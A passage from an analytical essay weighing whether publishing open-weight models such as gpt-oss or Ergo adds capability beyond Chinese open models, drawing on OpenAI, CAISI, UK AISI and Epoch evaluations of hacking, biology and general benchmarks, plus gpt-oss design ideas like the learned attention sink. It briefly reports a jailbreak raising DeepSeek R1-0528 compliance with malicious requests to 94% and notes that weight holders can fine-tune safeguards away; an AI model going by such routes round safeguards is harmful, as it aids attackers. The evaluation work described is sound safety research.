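OpenAI's results are therefore fairly strong evidence of parity where the models tied, but rather weak evidence that gpt-oss was better where it led. If Kimi K2 could match gpt-oss without the extra training, it would probably have been at least as good with it. The same training might also have let a Chinese model catch up on tests where gpt-oss led by a few points. TroubleshootingBench is again a partial exception, because gpt-oss led there even before the fine-tuning.

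Refusals would have given little protection against the Chinese models either. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. An attacker unwilling to pay for fine-tuning may have found R1-0528 more convenient than gpt-oss as released.

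Chinese models might have matched gpt-oss only in biology if its training had left it unusually weak there. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To check whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose developers had not made the same cut. The two models performed similarly on both general and biological tests, so the missing data seems to have made little difference.

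The hacking results don't show whether DeepSeek or Qwen would have done better or worse than gpt-oss, because the team compared gpt-oss only with o3. The team reasoned that o3 was already well below OpenAI's "high" risk threshold, so if gpt-oss fell short of o3, it must be below the threshold too. In professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, where a player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the exercises in simulated computer networks unaided. These results are reasonable evidence about the absolute risk from gpt-oss.

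OpenAI also didn't compare gpt-oss with Chinese models on AI research, the field that probably matters most to a Chinese laboratory. The AI self-improvement category in OpenAI's risk framework covers how well a model can do the work of AI engineers and researchers. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on real software problems, on code changes by its own employees and on reproducing published AI papers. It compared the results with those of o3 and o4-mini, which did best. Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning in this category because they thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold and that a little extra training was unlikely to help much.

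### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to check the fine-tuning method. One was METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. METR read an early draft, descriptions of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

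METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight, including five of the urgent ones, and partly addressed the sixth urgent one. OpenAI put the total at nine. Some of the changes affected the results. For example, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training material more like ProtocolQA to give gpt-oss a better chance of improving on the test.

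OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for classing a model as "high" risk. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry but did not share them. This is a serious problem for anyone checking whether gpt-oss was safe to publish, but less of a problem for comparisons with Chinese models, because the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

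METR checked whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make gpt-oss dangerous. It examined W in the formula, the capability of the released model, but not B, the rival's baseline. Its published review does not assess the Chinese models' scores, and METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

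### General tests

OpenAI compared gpt-oss's general abilities only with those of its own closed models, so comparisons with Chinese models have to come from outside testers. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), published the day after the release, gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 58 on the firm's Intelligence Index, compared with 59 for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 64 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. So gpt-oss was practically level with DeepSeek and clearly behind Qwen, despite being much smaller than either.

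Artificial Analysis found that gpt-oss placed similarly across most of its tests, with no particular weakness. Some early users disagreed. VentureBeat quotes the developer Kyle Corbitt calling the models "extremely spiky", meaning very good at the tasks OpenAI trained them for and bad at others.

gpt-oss-120b scored well below two Chinese models on one coding test, although Corbitt singled out coding as a strength. The test, Aider Polyglot, has models solve programming exercises in several languages by editing files. VentureBeat gave scores of 41.8% for gpt-oss-120b, 59.1% for Kimi K2 and 56.9% for DeepSeek R1, without specifying which version of R1.

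Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned at the time that early results might suffer from initial problems at the companies hosting the models. Such problems can explain only a little of the gap, because OpenAI itself reported 44.4% for gpt-oss-120b on the same test at the highest reasoning setting, still more than twelve points below R1 and nearly fifteen below Kimi K2. This score gave Chinese programmers no reason to switch to it for this kind of work.

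The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested gpt-oss as part of its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot released in November 2025. The table below gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. Of the two Chinese models in the table, only R1-0528 came out before gpt-oss.

| Test | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
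|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 42.2 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.6 | 44.6 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 77.7 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 71.2 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 82.3 | 87.6 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.9 | 73.3 | 84.3 |

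R1-0528 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests but lost on both hacking tests, by 6 points on CVE-Bench and 14 on Cybench. Someone who had only R1-0528 could therefore have raised their average score across the eight tests by about 2.5 points by using gpt-oss for hacking. Comparing the two models' averages misses this gain, because R1-0528's was higher (66.2 to 65.5). The release would have been worth much more to a military or criminal hacking group, which would give the hacking tests more weight.

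CAISI's figures show that gpt-oss was better at hacking than DeepSeek's best model, but not that it was better than every Chinese model. CAISI did not test Qwen3 235B or the original Kimi K2, both available by August 2025. Qwen3 scored five points higher than R1-0528 on the Intelligence Index and may have been better at hacking as well.

CAISI may also have underestimated gpt-oss. Its table lists the model as "gpt-oss", with no size or reasoning setting. The GPQA score of 71.2 is far below the 80.1 OpenAI reported for the larger model at the highest setting, and close to the 71.5 it reported for the smaller one. If CAISI tested the smaller model, or the larger one at a lower setting, then gpt-oss-120b at its highest setting was probably about level with R1-0528 in science and may have been even further ahead in hacking.

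Three months after gpt-oss was released, Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven of the eight tests, but gpt-oss still led by more than nine points on Cybench. That lead had very probably gone by July 2026, when CAISI judged that the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Even the much older Opus 4 was far ahead of gpt-oss on CVE-Bench and only slightly behind it on Cybench.

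US government statements that Chinese models are behind compare them with the best American models, most of which are closed. When NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. These comparisons would matter a great deal if OpenAI were considering publishing the weights of GPT-5, but a Chinese laboratory could be far behind GPT-5 and still have little use for gpt-oss.

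### Amazon's Ergo against Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chinese developers still led among open-weight models in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked models from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek as the top three. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and office work. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

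The obvious Chinese model to compare it with is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for about a month. When the model first became available in October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it had scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Artificial Analysis has revised the index since 2025, so these scores can't be compared with those of gpt-oss.

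Amazon (2026) published results for both models on nine public tests and three of its own. It took some of the public-test results from independent leaderboards and ran the other tests itself.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon's own tests** | | |
| AI SWE (software engineering) | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 |
| Code Quality | 32.1 | 28.1 |
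| **Public tests** | | |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| ProgramBench (coding) | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 29.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (professional work, Elo rating) | 1615 | 1672 |

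Kimi beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests, by 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 14 on Terminal-Bench Science. It also led on FrontierML, the test closest to an AI laboratory's own work. Ergo beat Kimi only on FrontierSWE v2, where another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, scored 30.2, only 1.3 points behind Ergo. Judging by the public tests alone, Ergo would add almost nothing to what Chinese users already had.

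Ergo won all three of Amazon's own tests, by 4 to 7 points. Amazon drew the tasks from its businesses, from retail to chip design, and kept their data out of training. It considers them the most objective measure of how a model will do on real work. Public tests can be misleading because developers can train for them, deliberately or not. On DeepSWE, Kimi and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5's score of 71.3. On Amazon's AI SWE test, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, far above both of them. Amazon had no obvious reason to make a competitor's closed model look good, so the public tests may well overstate how good the open models are.

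But that doesn't explain why Ergo did better than Kimi. Amazon may have trained Ergo on similar tasks from the same businesses without using the test questions, and it certainly designed the model for this sort of work. If so, Ergo might help a company whose work resembles Amazon's but not a Chinese company with different software and habits. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run both models on private tasks from a company that built neither.

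EconoTimes reports that Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models and fourth among all open-weight models on the Agent Arena Index, an outside ranking of models on multi-step tasks. The three models above it must come from other countries, most likely China. Sixteen months earlier, Artificial Analysis, OpenAI and CAISI had placed gpt-oss in much the same position, with Chinese models ahead on most tests and an American lead in a few areas.

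Amazon's table has no biology or hacking tests, and a high general score doesn't reliably predict ability in either. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore be a poor baseline for hacking, even though it is the best Chinese open-weight model for most other work. A fair test of what Ergo adds in hacking would also need to include GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models whose developers didn't cut hacking data.

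## Capabilities the rival has not matched

The argument doesn't apply when a Western company publishes something stronger than what China already has.

Chinese developers lead among open-weight models, but the strongest Western models are closed. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If an American company released the weights of its best closed model, Chinese users would very probably gain capabilities they couldn't get from a Chinese company.

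### The UK study of hacking skills

Some of the most detailed measurements of this gap come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it published its first public comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI gave each model 70 tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen tasks needed only a technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years in security, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten years. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

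At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

AISI chose the 70 tasks from a suite of 96 because it could compare the results with those of older models. When it ran the full suite with 50 million tokens per task, each Chinese model still matched the same closed models, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the token limit or the choice of tasks.

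AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, the leading closed models that July, nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

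AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to carry out the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Either problem would stop a user, though an expert could help with the first and better software around the model might fix the second. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

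### Later tests of Kimi

A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

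The difference was larger in writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. The testers used 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall because the test gives credit for earlier stages, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

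Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the counts. On a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version that starts the attacker outside the network, Kimi succeeded in one of ten runs and Mythos 5 never quite finished. With so few runs, either model could be somewhat better than the other.

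Constantin reported that Moonshot cut the model's hacking data, but the cut doesn't seem to have made the model a poor baseline for network attacks. The model refused none of the tasks. The cut may have had more effect on exploit writing, which AISI didn't test this time.

### What publishing a leading closed model would add

Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each. Unlike most ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted for the attacker to find, and its security controls are stronger. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both newer OpenAI models broke in on every completed run.

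If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra today, Chinese users would gain a capability that the best Chinese open model lacks entirely. GPT-6 Astra also has this capability, even though it scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index.

AISI turned off the models' hacking safeguards for these tests. OpenAI's ordinary customers can't do that, but anyone with the weights could train the safeguards away. So a release would help even a Chinese user who could already use the model through OpenAI's service.

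The gain would extend beyond hacking. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3 at its launch. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. If Fable 5's weights had been released that month, Chinese users could have had a better model on as many as 23 of the 35, even though Moonshot chose the tests.

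Publishing a closed model can also give a rival the results of computing power it doesn't have. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.9 × 10^24 operations for gpt-oss-120b, 4.8 × 10^24 for Qwen3 235B and 4.0 × 10^24 for DeepSeek R1-0528, so Chinese companies clearly had enough computing power to train a model like gpt-oss. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, nearly 14 times as much as for Qwen3.

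Developers can also catch up by using computing power more efficiently. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Less than six months after GPT-5's launch, it came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot seems to have made up for most of the missing computing power with better methods, though it had those extra months to find them.

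### Why the lag is not the time a release saves

If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, publishing a closed model's weights on the day it launches would save China roughly four to seven months in getting a tool of that quality. This estimate does not apply to later releases or to anything else China might gain from the weights.

Suppose Chinese open models would match a closed model L months after its launch, and its developer publishes the weights after d months. The release then brings the capability to Chinese users

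max(0, L − d)

months sooner. If L is five months, publishing on launch day saves five months, and publishing three months later saves two. After five months there is nothing left to save on that capability. By waiting, a developer could give the public an open model while giving China less of a head start.

Nobody knows L when the developer has to decide. Studies of the lag measure how long ago a closed model was as good as a new open one, which doesn't show how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and the 3.4 months don't include the time open models would need to gain those nine points. AISI similarly warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat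 the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models had made that April.

Even when the lag is measured backward from an open model, it depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, just above GPT-5, which was eight months older and scored 150.0. Gemini 3 Pro was five months older than Kimi K2.6 and scored higher, at 153.5. The lag could therefore be anywhere between five and eight months.

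The measured lag also depends on the test, and what matters to a particular user is the lag on their own kind of work. Epoch AI put the average lag for the best open models between January and May 2026 at four months. For hacking alone, its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI, whose tests included some non-public ones, put it at eight. CAISI's figure is more believable because it committed to its set of tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose the tests behind its own results.

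Getting a better model five months early also need not bring AI progress forward by five months. A hacking group can use the model for attacks throughout that time. A laboratory would mainly use it to help its researchers. If they work 10% faster with it than with the best Chinese model, they gain about two weeks of work over the five months. The laboratory could gain more if it also learned from the weights how to train better models, or less if it has plenty of programmers but is waiting for chips.

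### Efficiency as a capability

Doing the same work on less hardware is also a capability, and gpt-oss-120b is an example. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's models were "playing in a much lighter class" than DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The table assumes that all three models use OpenAI's compressed format of 4.25 bits per parameter. The last row gives their scores on Epoch's index.

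| | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 235 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 22 billion | 37 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 62 GB | 125 GB | 356 GB |
| 80 GB GPUs needed, at least | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 140.8 | 145.8 | 142.2 |

At eight bits per parameter, R1 would take up 671 GB, but a standard server with eight 80 GB GPUs has only 640 GB of GPU memory. Compressing R1 further to fit may reduce its accuracy. The same server could run eight copies of gpt-oss-120b. Each copy would do about a seventh of R1's computation per token, so the server could produce far more text.

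gpt-oss-120b has a smaller advantage over Qwen3. It uses half as much memory and roughly a quarter of the computation per token, but it scores five points lower on Epoch's index. The margins of error overlap, though Qwen3 was also ahead on the Intelligence Index. A Chinese company with enough GPUs would probably have chosen Qwen3 for difficult work, but gpt-oss-120b might have been better for sorting millions of customer messages.

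Chinese companies have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes them as "compute-poor" and reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A Chinese company could save computing power by using gpt-oss-120b instead of a bigger model, for example to serve customers or generate training text. But training its own next flagship model would take just as much computing power as before, and that is probably where a shortage of chips hurts most.

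A defender of the argument can reply, with good evidence, that Chinese laboratories soon had small, efficient models of their own. In February 2026, less than seven months after gpt-oss, Alibaba introduced Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters and uses three billion of them per token. In OpenAI's format, its weights would take up about 19 GB, less than a third of what gpt-oss-120b needs. It scored 144.9 on Epoch's index, compared with 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b. The margins of error overlap again, but even if the models were equally good, Qwen would be much cheaper to run.

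AISI also found the Chinese models cheaper to run. It estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last figure overstates DeepSeek's price advantage because its model didn't get as far, but on tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 still cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28 cents. These are advertised prices, which depend on profit margins as well as computation. CAISI found a much smaller difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

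The efficiency of gpt-oss probably helped Chinese users with few chips, but for about half a year at most. The gain may have been limited from the start, because Alibaba already offered Qwen models in many sizes. However, Alibaba's engineers could study gpt-oss while they worked on Qwen 3.5. If they learned anything useful from it, Alibaba would have taken longer to catch up without the release.

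Efficiency could matter again with a later release, because Kimi K3 needs nearly twenty 80 GB GPUs. If a Western company released an equally good model that ran on a single GPU, the two would tie on benchmarks, but thousands of Chinese users who can't run Kimi K3 could run the new model.

### How long a lead lasts

Since early 2026, Chinese open models have matched several abilities that only closed American models had before.

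| Ability | Closed model | Chinese open model | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, according to Epoch AI and CAISI | GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| General ability, according to CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI's 70 hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 months |
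| AISI's newer network ranges | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4.5 months |

The security company Irregular found a similar pattern on its own test of long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, every model it had evaluated scored zero. Closed models solved their first tasks early in 2026, and Kimi K3 reached the same point that summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

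These cases suggest that a capability usually stays unmatched for three to eight months. They may make catching up look quicker than it is, because the table leaves out capabilities that no Chinese model has matched, such as Zero Energy. The table also counts a capability as matched even if the Chinese model rarely succeeds. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, which isn't reliable enough for someone who needs the attack to work.

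A model may do well on tests long before people put it to practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released ten weeks later, rivalled the American models on general benchmarks, but the British and American testers found it far behind them in hacking. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence against Amodei's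 estimate because it matched Mythos 5 on networks in four and a half months, though nobody has yet shown that it can write exploits as well as Mythos 5.

Faisal reports that AISI expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so if the recent lag of four to seven months holds, a Chinese open model would match it between March and June. OpenAI would bring that date forward by three to six months if it published the weights now.

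The leads in the table are long enough to matter to an attacker, even if they may be short for a laboratory planning its next model. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. It did so in the time between developers publishing the fixes and users receiving the update, which is far shorter than any of those leads.

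## Design ideas that a matched model still reveals

A laboratory can learn from how a model works even if its own model is better. Xiaomi and DeepSeek, for example, both credit gpt-oss in their technical reports for a design idea they adopted. The idea, a learned attention sink, adds only a few thousand parameters to a model with 117 billion, and it improves a method of processing long texts that uses less computation. The formula for a release's value leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the rival learns only what the released model can do.

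### Attention and sliding windows

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. The attention step brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. In "The crew repaired the ship before it sailed", the model has to connect "it" with "ship".

Each layer has many attention heads, which do this separately. A head gives each token it can see a score, called a logit, which is higher the more relevant that token seems. A function called softmax then turns the logits into weights:

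weight of token j = exp(a_j) ÷ (the sum of exp(a_k) over all tokens k)

Here a_j is the logit of token j, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The head's output is a weighted average of information from the tokens. If "ship" has a weight of 0.9, most of the output comes from "ship".

Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1, so a head has to collect information from somewhere even when nothing is relevant. With two tokens, each gets a weight of 1/2 whether both logits are 0 or both are −10.

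With full attention, a head compares the current token with every earlier one. After 100,000 tokens, each head makes 100,000 comparisons for each new token, and the model has to keep data on all of them in memory. A sliding window limits the head to the most recent tokens. In gpt-oss, layers with a window of 128 tokens alternate with layers that use full attention. Information from outside the window can still reach the windowed layers indirectly, because each layer passes on what earlier layers collected.

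However, small windows can badly damage a model. Language models learn to put attention they don't need on the first few tokens of a text, called attention sinks, whatever those tokens mean. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) reports that the model's performance collapses once the window moves past these tokens. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues published a simple fix that keeps the first four tokens in view along with the most recent ones.

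### The learned sink

OpenAI gave each head another place to put unneeded attention. Each head in gpt-oss has one extra number, the sink, which training adjusts along with the other weights. It goes into the bottom half of the softmax formula:

weight of token j = exp(a_j) ÷ (exp(sink) + the sum of exp(a_k) over all tokens k)

The sink takes a share of the attention but contributes nothing to the output, so the weights of the real tokens can add up to less than 1. With two tokens and a sink all at logit 0, each token gets a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

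The sink matters most when no token is relevant. Suppose a head has learned a sink logit of 2. Two irrelevant tokens with logits of 0 then get about 11% of the attention each, so the head adds little. If one token has a logit of 6 instead, it gets 98%, almost as much as it would without the sink.

The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 heads each and one sink per head, for a total of 2,304 sinks. OpenAI described the idea in one sentence of its model card and gave no measurements of how much it helps.

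### Xiaomi's tests

Xiaomi did measure it in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which came out in January, five months after gpt-oss. The report presents a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. Of the model's 48 layers, 39 use 128-token windows and nine use full attention. On long texts, this cuts attention computation and the memory for earlier tokens by a factor of nearly six. Xiaomi writes that the model's sink "follows the design used in gpt-oss", and the formula is the same.

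To test the design, Xiaomi trained several versions of a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. Each version learned from 250 billion tokens before taking these tests:

| Version | MMLU (general knowledge) | BBH (hard reasoning) | TriviaQA (facts) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
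| 128-token windows, no sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| 128-token windows with sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

Without the sink, the model with windows did worse than the full-attention model on four of the five tests. Adding the sink raised its MMLU score by 3.4 points and its BBH score by 3.7, which put it ahead of the full-attention model on both. The sink made no difference on GSM8K. Xiaomi gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences on TriviaQA and MATH could be due to chance.

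After further training, the version with windows and a sink scored 17.3 on GSM-Infinite, a test of reasoning over very long texts, compared with 12.3 for full attention. It averaged 46.3 on three difficult reasoning tests, compared with 42.4 for full attention. Xiaomi didn't include the version without a sink in these comparisons, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the sink.

Window size also mattered. With a 512-token window and a sink, the model scored 19.6 on MRCR, another long-text test, compared with 34.4 for the 128-token window. OpenAI had also used a 128-token window, but Xiaomi credits gpt-oss only for the sink and justifies the window size with its own results.

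The sink's value to Xiaomi depends on what the company would have done without it. The gain of 3.4 points on MMLU assumes that Xiaomi would have used the same windows with no sink. That seems unlikely, because its own tests showed that windows without a sink were worse than full attention. If Xiaomi would otherwise have kept full attention, the sink gained it about one point on MMLU and made the large savings in memory and computation possible. For a company with limited access to chips, those savings probably mattered more than the extra point.

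Xiaomi has probably kept the sink since then. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), published in October, presents MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with just over a trillion parameters in which 60 of the 70 layers use 128-token windows. The paper mentions sinks only in the part of the model that processes images and refers to an earlier report for details of the text part. Xiaomi had little reason to remove the sink, since it had found that the windows worked worse without one. MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open-weight ranking until Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it, so an idea from gpt-oss may have helped Xiaomi build a far better model.

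### What DeepSeek took from gpt-oss

DeepSeek (2026) uses the same formula in its V4 models and cites both OpenAI's model card and Xiao and colleagues for it. Unlike MiMo, V4 compresses groups of earlier tokens into single entries to handle long texts. Its heads attend to those entries and to the most recent 128 tokens. The sink lets a head's total attention fall close to zero.

DeepSeek gives no comparison of V4 with and without the sink. For texts of a million tokens, V4-Pro stores earlier tokens in a tenth of the memory that DeepSeek's previous model needed, but DeepSeek attributes this mainly to compression. Xiaomi's results don't show how much the sink helps V4 either, because the two designs differ so much. DeepSeek evidently thought the sink worth including, but it may have made only a small difference.

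DeepSeek may have gained more from another part of gpt-oss. While DeepSeek was training V4, the model's error on the training text sometimes jumped. Restoring an earlier copy of the model helped for a while, but the jumps returned. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the experts, the small sub-networks that handle different tokens.

One of DeepSeek's two remedies for unstable training was SwiGLU clamping, for which it cites the gpt-oss model card. SwiGLU is a calculation inside each expert that multiplies two numbers, and clamping limits those numbers. DeepSeek kept one between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10. It found that this removed the extreme values and made training much more stable without making the model worse.

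DeepSeek doesn't give figures for this either, and it cites earlier work on clamping from 2017 and 2024. But *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from StepFun, another Chinese developer, provides separate evidence that the technique is useful. It describes a few experts whose outputs grew out of control late in training, although the model's overall error looked normal. Limiting the experts' weights only delayed the problem, but clipping the values inside the experts solved it. A failed training run for a model of V4's size would waste a lot of computing power, so a reliable way to prevent one could be more valuable than a point or two on a benchmark.

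OpenAI mentioned clamping only in a footnote of the gpt-oss model card, without giving the limits. The code OpenAI published for running the model includes them, because the model wouldn't work as intended without the same calculation.

DeepSeek also cites the card when it discusses MXFP4, the compressed format that OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss's weights and that DeepSeek uses for V4's experts. It credits the format to Rouhani and colleagues, who described it in 2023, and cites OpenAI only on how much memory the experts take up. The citation is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek learned about the format from gpt-oss.

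### What was already public

Most of the idea behind the learned sink was public before gpt-oss. In 2023 Miller proposed "off-by-one" attention, which adds a constant to the softmax denominator, according to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026). The constant is 1, which is the same as fixing the sink at zero, as in the example where each token gets 1/3. OpenAI let each head learn its own sink value instead. The model card compares the sink to Miller's idea and to earlier work on attention sinks.

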